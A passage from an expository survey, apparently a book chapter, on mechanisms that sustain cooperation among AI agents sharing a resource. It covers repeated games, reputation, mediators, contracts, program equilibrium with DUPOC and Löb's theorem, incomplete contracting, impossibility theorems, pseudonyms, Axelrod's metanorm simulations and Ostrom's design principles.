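The token scheme needs a site that can discard posts. The four mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues study remove none of the agents' options and add no money from outside.

**Repetition.** Suppose A's and B's agents play the standard dilemma again and again, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that another follows. Each uses a strategy called grim trigger, which keeps to its share until anyone exceeds theirs and exceeds it in every round after that. If both keep to their shares throughout, each expects 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, which equals 2/(1 − *δ*). If A exceeds its share in the first round, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good for A if:

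2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. By defecting, A gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so A does at least as well by cooperating if it expects at least one more round on average. The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

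Punishment need not last forever. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that see only the last few rounds. With *δ* = 0.8 and a three-round memory, a defector gains 1 and then loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952. A shorter memory also reduces the harm from mistakes, whereas under grim trigger, one network fault that makes A's agent appear to exceed its share would end cooperation permanently.

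**Reputation.** If agents meet a new partner each round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so other agents must punish the defector. The proof uses a rule under which every agent starts as "good" and becomes "bad" if it defects when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate when everyone in the match is good, and defect otherwise.

Under this rule, an agent can defect against a bad partner without losing its own good label. But to apply the rule, agents need more than a list of each other's past actions. If B's record shows a defection in round 7, A must also know whether B's partner in that round was good, which depends on that partner's earlier partners, and so on. The rule also gives newcomers a good label, so a defector can clear its record by rejoining under a new name. The token scheme avoids this by giving newcomers no tokens.

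**Mediators.** A mediator is a third party to which agents may hand their decision, and which acts by a published plan. Suppose the plan is to keep to the shares if both agents delegate, and to exceed the share of any agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | B delegates | B keeps to its share | B exceeds its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A keeps to its share** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
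| **A exceeds its share** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because A never gets less by delegating than by exceeding its share. The mediator collects no fines and needs no record of the past. But with many agents this particular plan is fragile, because a single agent that refuses to delegate makes the mediator defect for all the others.

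**Contracts.** A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the agents. Suppose A and B accept a contract under which an agent that keeps to its share collects 2 from the other. If both keep to their shares, the payments cancel and each ends with 2. If only A exceeds its share, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and B gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both exceed their shares, no one pays and each gets 1. So A gets 2 by keeping to its share and 1 by exceeding it, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 would also make keeping to its share the better choice for A.

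Both agents have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents also need something they can transfer, and a way to establish who did what. Many contracts are incomplete, meaning they do not distinguish every circumstance that matters to the parties.

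### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every agent *i* does better in an outcome *a* than in some equilibrium *s\** of the original game, so that *uᵢ*(*a*) > *uᵢ*(*s\**), then each of these mechanisms can sustain the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough *δ*, and reputation records must include partners' partners. Subgame perfect means that the strategies are still an equilibrium at every later point, even after an agent has departed from them. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

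The proof has the same structure each time. The agents' strategies are to play *a*, and to fall back on *s\** if anyone departs from the plan. The fallback is credible because *s\** is already an equilibrium, so no agent gains by refusing to take part in it. It deters departures because every agent prefers *a*. In a repeated game, the loss must also be large enough to outweigh the one-time gain:

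largest one-time gain ≤ (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) × (*uᵢ*(*a*) − *uᵢ*(*s\**))

In the standard dilemma, the gain and the loss per round are both 1, so the threshold is again 1/2. For mediators and contracts, the proof adds a stage in which agents propose plans and vote on them. Each agent proposes and approves only the plan that leads to *a*.

Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If B will defect in every round whatever A does, A only loses by cooperating. Delegating gains A nothing if B ignores the mediator, and a contract has no effect if B rejects it. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not show that a language model will recognise it, choose it or carry it out correctly. In experiments, language models cooperated much more under some of the mechanisms than under others.

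Outside payments can sometimes remove the bad equilibrium. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz apply this idea to principals choosing which agents to deploy. In one example, two principals each choose whether their negotiating agent uses free-form language or a structured format. If both choose language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any principal who chooses language when the other does not. Each principal then does best by choosing language whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

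The promise costs nothing because both agents choosing language was already an equilibrium. In the standard dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so a sponsor relying on bonuses alone would have to pay each cooperating agent at least 1 every round. But under the mediator's plan above, both agents delegating is an equilibrium. If a sponsor also promises a small bonus to any agent that delegates alone, delegating becomes strictly better than the alternatives whatever the other agent does. Universal defection is then no longer an equilibrium, and the sponsor again pays nothing. This works only if the agents believe the sponsor's promises. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could make or enforce such payments.

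A mediator can also ban a design, but a ban that raises the total payoff may not help everyone. In another of their examples, two principals choose models for contract bargaining, and one can add a tool that looks up market prices. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the principal who loses it from 3.90 to 3.85. That principal would have reason to resist or evade the ban.

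### Programs that read each other

Announcing a plan in advance helps an inspector but not an agent in a one-shot dilemma. If A's agent commits to staying within its share, B's best reply is still to exceed its own. Tewolde and colleagues list this kind of commitment among the measures that cannot resolve such dilemmas, along with non-binding talk and recommendations from a third party. A conditional commitment, such as "I will cooperate if you will", would be more useful. But if both agents say this, it isn't clear what either will do.

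*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives such promises a precise meaning. Each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a single round, with no fines, records or payments.

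Tennenholtz extends this to games with any number of players. If one player's program differs, the others take the actions that minimize that player's payoff. Such programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which every player gets at least what it could secure against this punishment. In the standard dilemma that minimum is 1, so the programs can sustain mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation.

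Comparing texts is very fragile. If firm B's programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, B's program behaves as before, but its text no longer matches and A's program defects. Two programs in different languages could never cooperate in this way, however similar their behaviour. Cooperation would also break down whenever one firm updated its agent before the other did. The method therefore fails for agents in open systems, which are written and updated separately.

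One fix is to respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. The small chance of immediate cooperation prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. With *ε* = 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, but a program that always defects can exploit this one 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) describes such programs as relatively robust because they respond in the same way to any two programs that act the same.

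Another repair is to have programs search for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour, which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. One such program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every possible proof up to *k* characters long and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, DUPOC cannot be exploited, since it never cooperates with a program that defects. Another program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect.

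The limit on proof length can decide the result. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates and loses out, because proving that its opponent defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This case is harder to predict because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% said that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

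Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. The theorem applies here to the statement "both programs cooperate". If this statement had a short proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, such a proof exists. The programs can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, so Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that also limits proof length.

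By the same reasoning, CUPOD fails to cooperate with its own copy, even though it cooperates by default. A short proof that the two copies will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and they do. DUPOC, which defects by default, does cooperate with its own copy. Critch and colleagues suggest that, similarly, two human institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well might start to defect once they become transparent. They advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first.

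DUPOC cooperates with any program that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, even if that program is not a copy of DUPOC and is written in a different language. This gives programmers a reason to write clear code, since DUPOC defects against a cooperative program that is too complicated to analyse. The results also hold with some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability *q* on finding a proof that the other does so with probability at least *q*, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or 80% if *q* is 0.9.

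Critch and colleagues could not work out the result of some simple pairings. They conjecture, without proof, that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The programs look for proofs by checking every string in alphabetical order, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that programs could try likely proofs first, but leave open whether a practical version would run on an ordinary computer. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) accounts for computation time by reducing payoffs according to how long the programs take.

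Proofs about an LLM agent are much harder, because its decisions depend on billions of learned numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters, which read other agents' code and estimate what it will do. This avoids the search for a proof but gives up the guarantee against exploitation, since the estimate may be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that play for them. The programs are ordinary code, so the other players and outside auditors can read them.

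All these methods assume that each agent runs the code it shows. In Tennenholtz's model, this is true because one computer receives and runs all the programs. In an open environment, firm B could publish a copy of DUPOC and run something else. The three firms would therefore need either a host they all trust to run their agents or a way to certify that each agent runs its published code.

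## Proofs of what rules cannot guarantee

Fines, contracts and mediators work only if whoever applies them knows what the agents did and in what circumstances. Economists and computer scientists have proved that when some of this information is missing, rules often cannot secure all the gains the agents could have made. Each proof depends on assumptions, and a designer can sometimes avoid its result by dropping one of them, though doing so has drawbacks.

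### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract with a human worker. Ideally, the contract would be complete, specifying the reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long held that such contracts are routinely impossible, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at a fixed price is incomplete, since the parties probably don't want it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

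Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because outside institutions fill them. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes would knock it over. A longer list of rules would not solve this, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that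 AI systems will need a way to consult outside norms, as the worker does. For the three firms that share a computing service, this would mean appointing someone to settle unforeseen cases, and building agents that can predict that person's rulings.

Stronger incentives can make a gap in the rules worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that weaker rewards for a measurable task can be better when the agent also has tasks that nobody can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, if the service rewards agents for sending few requests, they may pack more work into each one. A weaker reward would reduce this distortion, but the agents would also try less hard to limit their requests.

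### The welfare-loss theorem

Suppose the shared service slows down for one of two equally likely reasons, a memory fault or a surge in traffic. Firm A's agent maintains the service, and only that agent can tell which. Restarting the machines fixes a memory fault, limiting traffic fixes a surge, and switching to a backup system helps somewhat in either case. The table gives the total gain to the three firms, with A's share in brackets.

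| | Memory fault | Traffic surge |
|---|---|---|
| **Restart** | 10 (A: 1) | 0 (A: 2) |
| **Limit traffic** | 0 (A: 0) | 10 (A: −1) |
| **Use the backup** | 6 (A: 0) | 6 (A: 0) |

A restart clears the queue and lets A's jobs go first. This benefits A most in a surge, when the queue is long. Without a contract, A's agent therefore always restarts the machines, and the total averages 5.

If a contract could refer to the cause, it could require the right action each time, and the total would always be 10. But if the log records only the action, a contract that always requires a restart, or always requires limiting traffic, yields 5 on average, and one that always requires the backup yields 6. Adding bonuses doesn't improve on this. A bonus must be at least 3 to make A's agent limit traffic in a surge, because the agent gets 2 from restarting and −1 from limiting traffic. But any bonus above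 1 also makes the agent limit traffic in a memory fault. The same conflict arises between every other pair of actions, so the firms can secure at most 6.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove a general version of this result. They group the states of the world into cells, where a cell contains states that the contract cannot tell apart. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all its states, as with the memory fault and the surge. They define the cooperation gap of a mechanism *M* as

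Δ(*M*) = average over states *ω* of [*W\**(*ω*) − *W*(*M*, *ω*)]

where *W\**(*ω*) is the highest possible total payoff in state *ω*, and *W*(*M*, *ω*) is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under *M*. The theorem is that Δ(*M*) is above zero for every mechanism that meets their assumptions. The gap is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any outcome that is not the best. In the example this bound is ½ × 4 = 2, and the actual loss is 4.

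The proof by Huang and colleagues is short because the loss follows almost immediately from one assumption, that under every mechanism the designer can use, there is some chance of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. An incontractible cell does not by itself guarantee a loss. If A gained 2 from restarting in a memory fault and 1 in a surge, and nothing from the other actions, a bonus of 1.5 for limiting traffic would lead its agent to the right action each time, even though the log never shows the cause.

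The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, some defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, so any fine or reward applies equally to both and cannot change the agent's choice. In the other, the designer can verify the defection but cannot punish it enough, for example because the agent gains 5 from defecting and the largest possible fine is 4. They claim that no "realistic" mechanism ("common" in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*) can eliminate the loss, but both words are less precise than the assumption.

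This does not contradict Tewolde and colleagues' theorem that contracts can sustain any outcome that every agent prefers to some equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the contracts apply to one known game and can refer to every action in it.

If the firms could measure the total gain afterwards, they could avoid the loss by paying A's agent a little over 30% of it. In a surge, the agent would then get more than −1 + 3 = 2 by limiting traffic, which is more than it would get by restarting. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proves a related positive result for a principal who can set a payment for each action after seeing the state. The principal first experiments to learn which payments work, then uses them to steer the agent. If the agent also learns reasonably well, the average welfare loss shrinks towards zero, but the principal has to fund the payments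 and a long period of experiments.

Huang and colleagues also discuss an objection by the economists Maskin and Tirole. If the parties can forecast the probabilities of their future payoffs and commit never to renegotiate, they may not need to describe the physical circumstances, because they can write the contract in terms of payoffs. Other economists doubt that real parties can calculate this well or keep such a commitment. Software might make the commitment easier to keep, but the parties would then be unable to correct a contract that turned out badly.

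### Agents that weigh others' welfare

Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents as well as the rules. A prosocial agent maximises *uᵢ* + *λW*, where *uᵢ* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all agents, and *λ* is the weight it gives that total. In the standard dilemma, an agent that exceeds its share gains 1 and reduces the total by 1, so it cooperates if *λ* is above 1. In the maintenance example, a weight above 0.3 is enough. This weight has the same effect on A's agent as a 30% share of the gain, but no one has to verify the gain.

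Except in some ties, a large enough *λ* makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state, provided the agents can identify that outcome. Any equilibrium that was already efficient remains one. However, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which altruism made results worse in congestion games, where agents choose among resources that slow down with use. They reply that these games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. Agents choosing among several servers for the same service could be playing a congestion game.

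The theory was tested by having five language models play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in 30 scenarios. Each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, which a contract could not detect. In some conditions the two agents could first negotiate a contract, either without enforcement or with a program that could fine them, transfer points or override their choices. The table gives the percentage of games that reached the best total payoff, averaged over the models.

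| | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| **Contract without enforcement** | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| **Contract enforced by code** | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated in 82% of games but reached the best outcome in only 39%, because they often put in less hidden effort. In a version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, a difference that could be due to chance. Both findings fit the theorem.

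The middle column, however, weakens the conclusion that agents must be prosocial. Agents that were not told whose payoff to maximise reached the best outcome in almost nine out of ten games once they had a contract, even an unenforced one. The results in the right-hand column are unsurprising, since the researchers told those agents to maximise the total they then measured.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which five agents fished from a shared lake for up to 12 months. With a fixed growth rate, the agents could catch at most 600 tons sustainably. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and kept the lake productive for about four more months.

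One objection is that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. If A's agent has a *λ* of 2 and B's has a *λ* of 0, A's agent keeps to its share while B's takes more than its share, so A gets 0 and B gets 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defecting agent can make a shared resource collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before cooperating. This would require a trusted host or certified code, as program equilibrium does.

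Principals may also object to an agent being generous with their resources. An agent with a *λ* of 1 will give up 5 of its firm's credits whenever this brings another firm more than 10. Firm A might accept this if the other firms' agents did the same, but it may have different obligations to its shareholders or customers. Huang and colleagues note that maximising a total can produce unfair outcomes, and their experiments exclude such cases by design.

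Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict dilemma, where an agent always gains by defecting, every agent gets more when all cooperate fully than when all are selfish. But this does not give any one firm a reason to deploy a prosocial agent. Suppose firms A and B each choose between a selfish agent and one that always cooperates because its *λ* is above 1. Their choice of agents then has the same payoffs as the original dilemma, so each firm does better with the selfish agent whatever the other does.

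A model developer could avoid this by building the same weight into every customer's agent. Customers would then lose some control over their own agents, and the developer would have to stop them from overriding the weight. In the fishing simulation, a short passage in the prompt was all that made an agent selfish or prosocial.

### Trade under private information

Private information can also prevent efficient trade, even if a contract covers every action. Suppose firm A has an hour of unused capacity that firm B might buy. The hour is worth *v*₁ to A and *v*₂ to B, and each firm knows only its own value. Both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally, a trading mechanism would have four properties:

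- It is efficient, so the hour changes hands whenever B values it more than A does.
- It balances its budget, so no outsider has to add money.
- It is voluntary, so neither firm expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- It is incentive-compatible, so each firm does best by reporting its true value if the other does too.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no mechanism can have all four of these properties: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, each side does best by reporting its value honestly, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider subsidizes the trade. The proof covers one buyer and one seller whose values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges. It also covers free-form bargaining, because any equilibrium of a bargaining game has an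 equivalent mechanism in which both sides honestly report their values.

Each side can get a better price by misstating its value. One way to prevent this is to make each firm's price independent of its own report. If A reports 0.4 and B reports 0.6, B pays 0.4 and A receives 0.6. Neither can improve its price by lying, but someone has to supply the missing 0.2. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) points out this deficit and applies the theorem to negotiations over building retrofits. It concludes that the useful question is which property to give up, and with what consequences.

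If budget balance is given up to keep the other three properties, the sponsor must pay a subsidy that averages at least 1/6 per pair of firms. The pair's expected gain from efficient trade is also 1/6.

If the designer gives up efficiency instead, the best mechanism has the firms trade only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 1/4. In a simple bargaining game that achieves this, both firms name a price at the same time and trade at the average if B's is higher. In equilibrium, A asks for ⅔*v*₁ + ¼ and B offers ⅔*v*₂ + 1⁄12. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, A asks for about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have helped both. Overall, the firms trade in 9/32 of cases instead of half, but they get 27/32 of the possible gain because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

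A fixed price of 0.5 is simpler still, because each firm only has to accept or refuse, and neither gains by lying. In the example, it secures three quarters of the possible gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The designer could also drop the requirement that trade be voluntary. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite mechanisms that are efficient and need no subsidy. Under these mechanisms, however, some firms that know their own values expect to do worse than with no trade. An owner of all three departments could impose such a mechanism, but independent firms could leave. The conflict weakens in larger markets. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many economists have shown that trade approaches full efficiency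 as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Such a market requires enough firms with interchangeable capacity to sell.

### Cheap pseudonyms

Reputation can replace some of these payments, but only if agents cannot easily shed a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large population that plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. In each round, some players leave and the same number join. Everyone can see the history of every name, but a player can freely take a new name, and nobody can then tell that player from a genuine newcomer.

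If players cannot change their names, full cooperation is an equilibrium as long as no more than half of them leave each round. In this equilibrium, players cooperate with newcomers and with veterans in good standing, and defect against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because in the standard dilemma a player that defected and took a new name every round would get 3 each time instead of 2.

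The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans that defect against them. In each such meeting, the newcomer gets 0 and the veteran gets 3. A veteran that defects against another veteran gains 1 now, but must then take a new name and, if newcomers are rare, gets about 0 instead of 2 in the next round. This deters defection if the veteran is at least 50% likely to stay for another round.

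The loss falls on honest newcomers. A newcomer and a veteran get a total of 3, instead of the 4 they would have got by cooperating. If a tenth of the players are new each round, the players lose between 9% and 10% of the gains from cooperation.

Players could avoid this loss with a grim trigger for the whole population, under which everyone stops cooperating for good after any defection, because an offender would then suffer even under a new name. But one mistake, or one malicious player, would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there is a small but persistent chance of mistakes or malice, no equilibrium in a large population sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. The token scheme for monitoring posts also imposes a form of dues, because newcomers start with no tokens.

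The designer can charge an entry fee so that names are no longer free. Newcomers can then be trustworthy from the start, because anyone who defects must pay again for a new name, but the fee excludes players who would gain little from taking part. A slow registration process also discourages new names, but it wastes everyone's time.

Requiring real names solves the problem but sacrifices privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without anonymity. As a compromise, they propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An issuer gives each person only one identifier for each area of activity, and uses encryption so that nobody can link it to the person's real name. The issuer must be able to tell people apart reliably. For software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because a firm can create any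 number of copies of an agent.

### Several principals with one agent

A single agent can also have several principals, as when A's maintenance agent works for all three firms. Economists call this common agency when the agent takes one action that affects all its principals and each principal offers its own payments. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) explain in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* that the principals naturally compete, since they may want different actions. Suppose firm B gains 6 if the agent runs B's job first, and firm C gains 5 if C's job goes first. C would pay up to 5, so B has to offer about 5 to win, even if the agent has no cost to cover. The two firms together then keep only about 1 of the 6 they could have shared.

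Bhaskar and colleagues study how much principals can gain by cooperating. In their model, the agent does a separate task for each principal and can choose a different action for each. The principals cannot see these actions, but they share the outcomes and design a joint contract to maximise their combined profit. With just two identical principals, the combined profit can be almost *n* times as large as when they act separately, where *n* is the number of actions available to the agent in each task. It can never be more than *n* times as large.

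With enough identical principals, the joint contract gives them almost the whole gain from the agent's work. A thousand outcomes are much better evidence of whether an agent was careless than a single failed job, so the principals can induce the most valuable action while paying the agent little more than its costs. A human contractor or another firm's agent might refuse such terms if it had a better offer.

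To get these gains, the principals must act together and share data they may prefer to keep private. They may not need to cooperate fully, however. If each principal's payment can vary by a small percentage with the others' outcomes, the combined profit can still rise almost *n*-fold in some cases. The benefit is small if the payment can vary by only a small fixed amount.

Finding the best joint contract is NP-hard when the principals' tasks differ, even if each task has only three actions and three outcomes. When the tasks are identical and each has few actions and outcomes, a computer can find the best contract in time polynomial in the number of principals.

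## Simulations with programmed and learning agents

Agents may never reach a cooperative equilibrium if they start with other strategies and adapt by copying successful agents or by trial and error. Researchers study this with simulations, in which a program runs thousands of encounters and records how the agents' behaviour changes. The experimenter chooses the payoffs, how agents adapt and which violations they can commit, and the result may depend on any of these choices.

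### Norms and metanorms

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an early and influential simulation of this kind in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it and tested it further in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents each get one chance to defect per round. An agent that defects gains 3 and each of the other 19 loses 1, so the group loses 16. For each chance, the program draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent will see the defection. The agent receives *S* before deciding. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, which takes 9 from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

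Each agent has two inherited traits. Boldness is the highest risk of being seen that the agent will accept, so it defects if *S* is below its boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After four rounds, the program replaces the population with a new generation. Agents that scored well above the average get two offspring, those well below it get none, and the rest get one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, apart from occasional random mutations.

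Under these rules, the norm against defection collapses. Everyone benefits when an agent deters defectors, but only the punisher loses the 2 points, so enforcement is itself a social dilemma. Forgiving agents score higher and leave more offspring. Once few agents punish, bold agents do best, and eventually nearly everyone defects. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations had three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

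Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. An agent that fails to punish loses 9 points for each agent that punishes it, and each punisher loses 2. The probability of being seen is again *S*, and an agent's vengefulness now determines how often it punishes both kinds of offender. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

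Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations. But when they let 1,000 runs continue for up to a million generations, the norm usually collapsed. The starting conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually turn any population into any other.

This happens because enforcement weakens when violations become rare. If every agent is fully vengeful, a defector gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead of each of them. It then loses an average of 19 × 9 × *S* = 171*S* to punishment, while each of the others loses an average of 2*S* by punishing it, so it falls back by 169*S*. Defecting therefore puts an agent ahead only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, so the remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone sees. If *S* is 1%, an agent that ignores a defection avoids losing 2 points by punishing it,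 and loses an average of only 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62 to metapunishment. Forgiving agents then become more common, metapunishment becomes rarer, and boldness rises again. In some periods no one defects, so vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and may drift downwards by chance.

Whether the norm lasted depended on several details of the model. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the payoffs for metapunishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. They consider the smaller payoffs more realistic, since an agent in the original model could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish. The norm also collapsed faster when they lowered the mutation rate, or when agents reproduced by winning contests between random pairs. But when they raised the payoff for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run, because the stronger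 temptation kept defections visible enough for agents to catch others who ignored them.

This suggests that in a system like the shared service, a rule can lose its enforcers if agents rarely break it, as in the token scheme for checking posts. How long this takes depends on how fast the agents adapt. If firms replace their agents weekly, 100 generations take about two years and a million take over 19,000 years, but if agents adapt every minute, a million generations would take less than two years.

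The metanorm also relies on a single trait controlling both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents could follow the norm and leave enforcement to others. In an open system, nothing stops a firm from building an agent that does this.

### Principles from human commons

Axelrod's agents cannot talk, appoint a monitor or change the rules, whereas people who share a resource often do all three. Elinor Ostrom describes how they do so in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009). She and her colleagues collected many case studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and she looked for specific rules that the long-lasting ones had in common. She found none, but she did find eight more general principles:

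1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource and what it includes.
2. Proportionality: what users may take fits local conditions and what they contribute.
3. Collective choice: most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or are accountable to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and usually start small.
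6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: in large systems, small groups govern local matters and larger bodies govern what connects them.

Ostrom reports that Michael Cox classified 33 papers that had tested the principles. Of these, 24 supported them moderately or strongly, four were neutral and five were negative. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) extended the analysis to 91 studies and found the principles well supported. These studies observed existing communities, so they cannot establish that adopting the principles would make a resource last. Ostrom also distinguishes the principles, which concern why some institutions endure, from the conditions that lead people to create an institution,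 such as dependence on the resource.

Graduated sanctions surprised Ostrom because, according to the economics of crime, a fine should outweigh the expected gain from an offence, and in many lasting systems the first penalty is far too small for that. She suggests that the penalty shows the offender that others notice violations, and reassures everyone else that they are not alone in following the rules. This depends on people who are willing to cooperate as long as others do. A software agent might ignore a token fine unless its builder has programmed it to respond or its principal reads the notice.

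### Ostrom's principles as code

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned the first six principles into formal rules using the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a record of events. One rule adds one to a member's count of offences when the monitor reports that the member took more than its ration. Another gives the agent in the role of head the power to impose the sanction for that number of offences.

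Pitt and colleagues then simulated 120 agents drawing on a common resource, of which 100 were members of the institution and 20 were outsiders. The resource could hold 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps. At each step, members asked for about 50 units each, the head allocated what was available, and the agents took their units. An agent could take more than its allocation, and outsiders could take units without permission. A run ended early if the resource ran out or no members were left. They ran each combination of principles 100 times.

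In the easiest setting, all members obeyed and half the outsiders stole. With enforced boundaries alone, the resource ran out in every run after about 140 steps. When the institution also allocated the resource among members, a fifth of the runs lasted more than twice as long. When members could also vote at each step on how to allocate it, every run reached the end.

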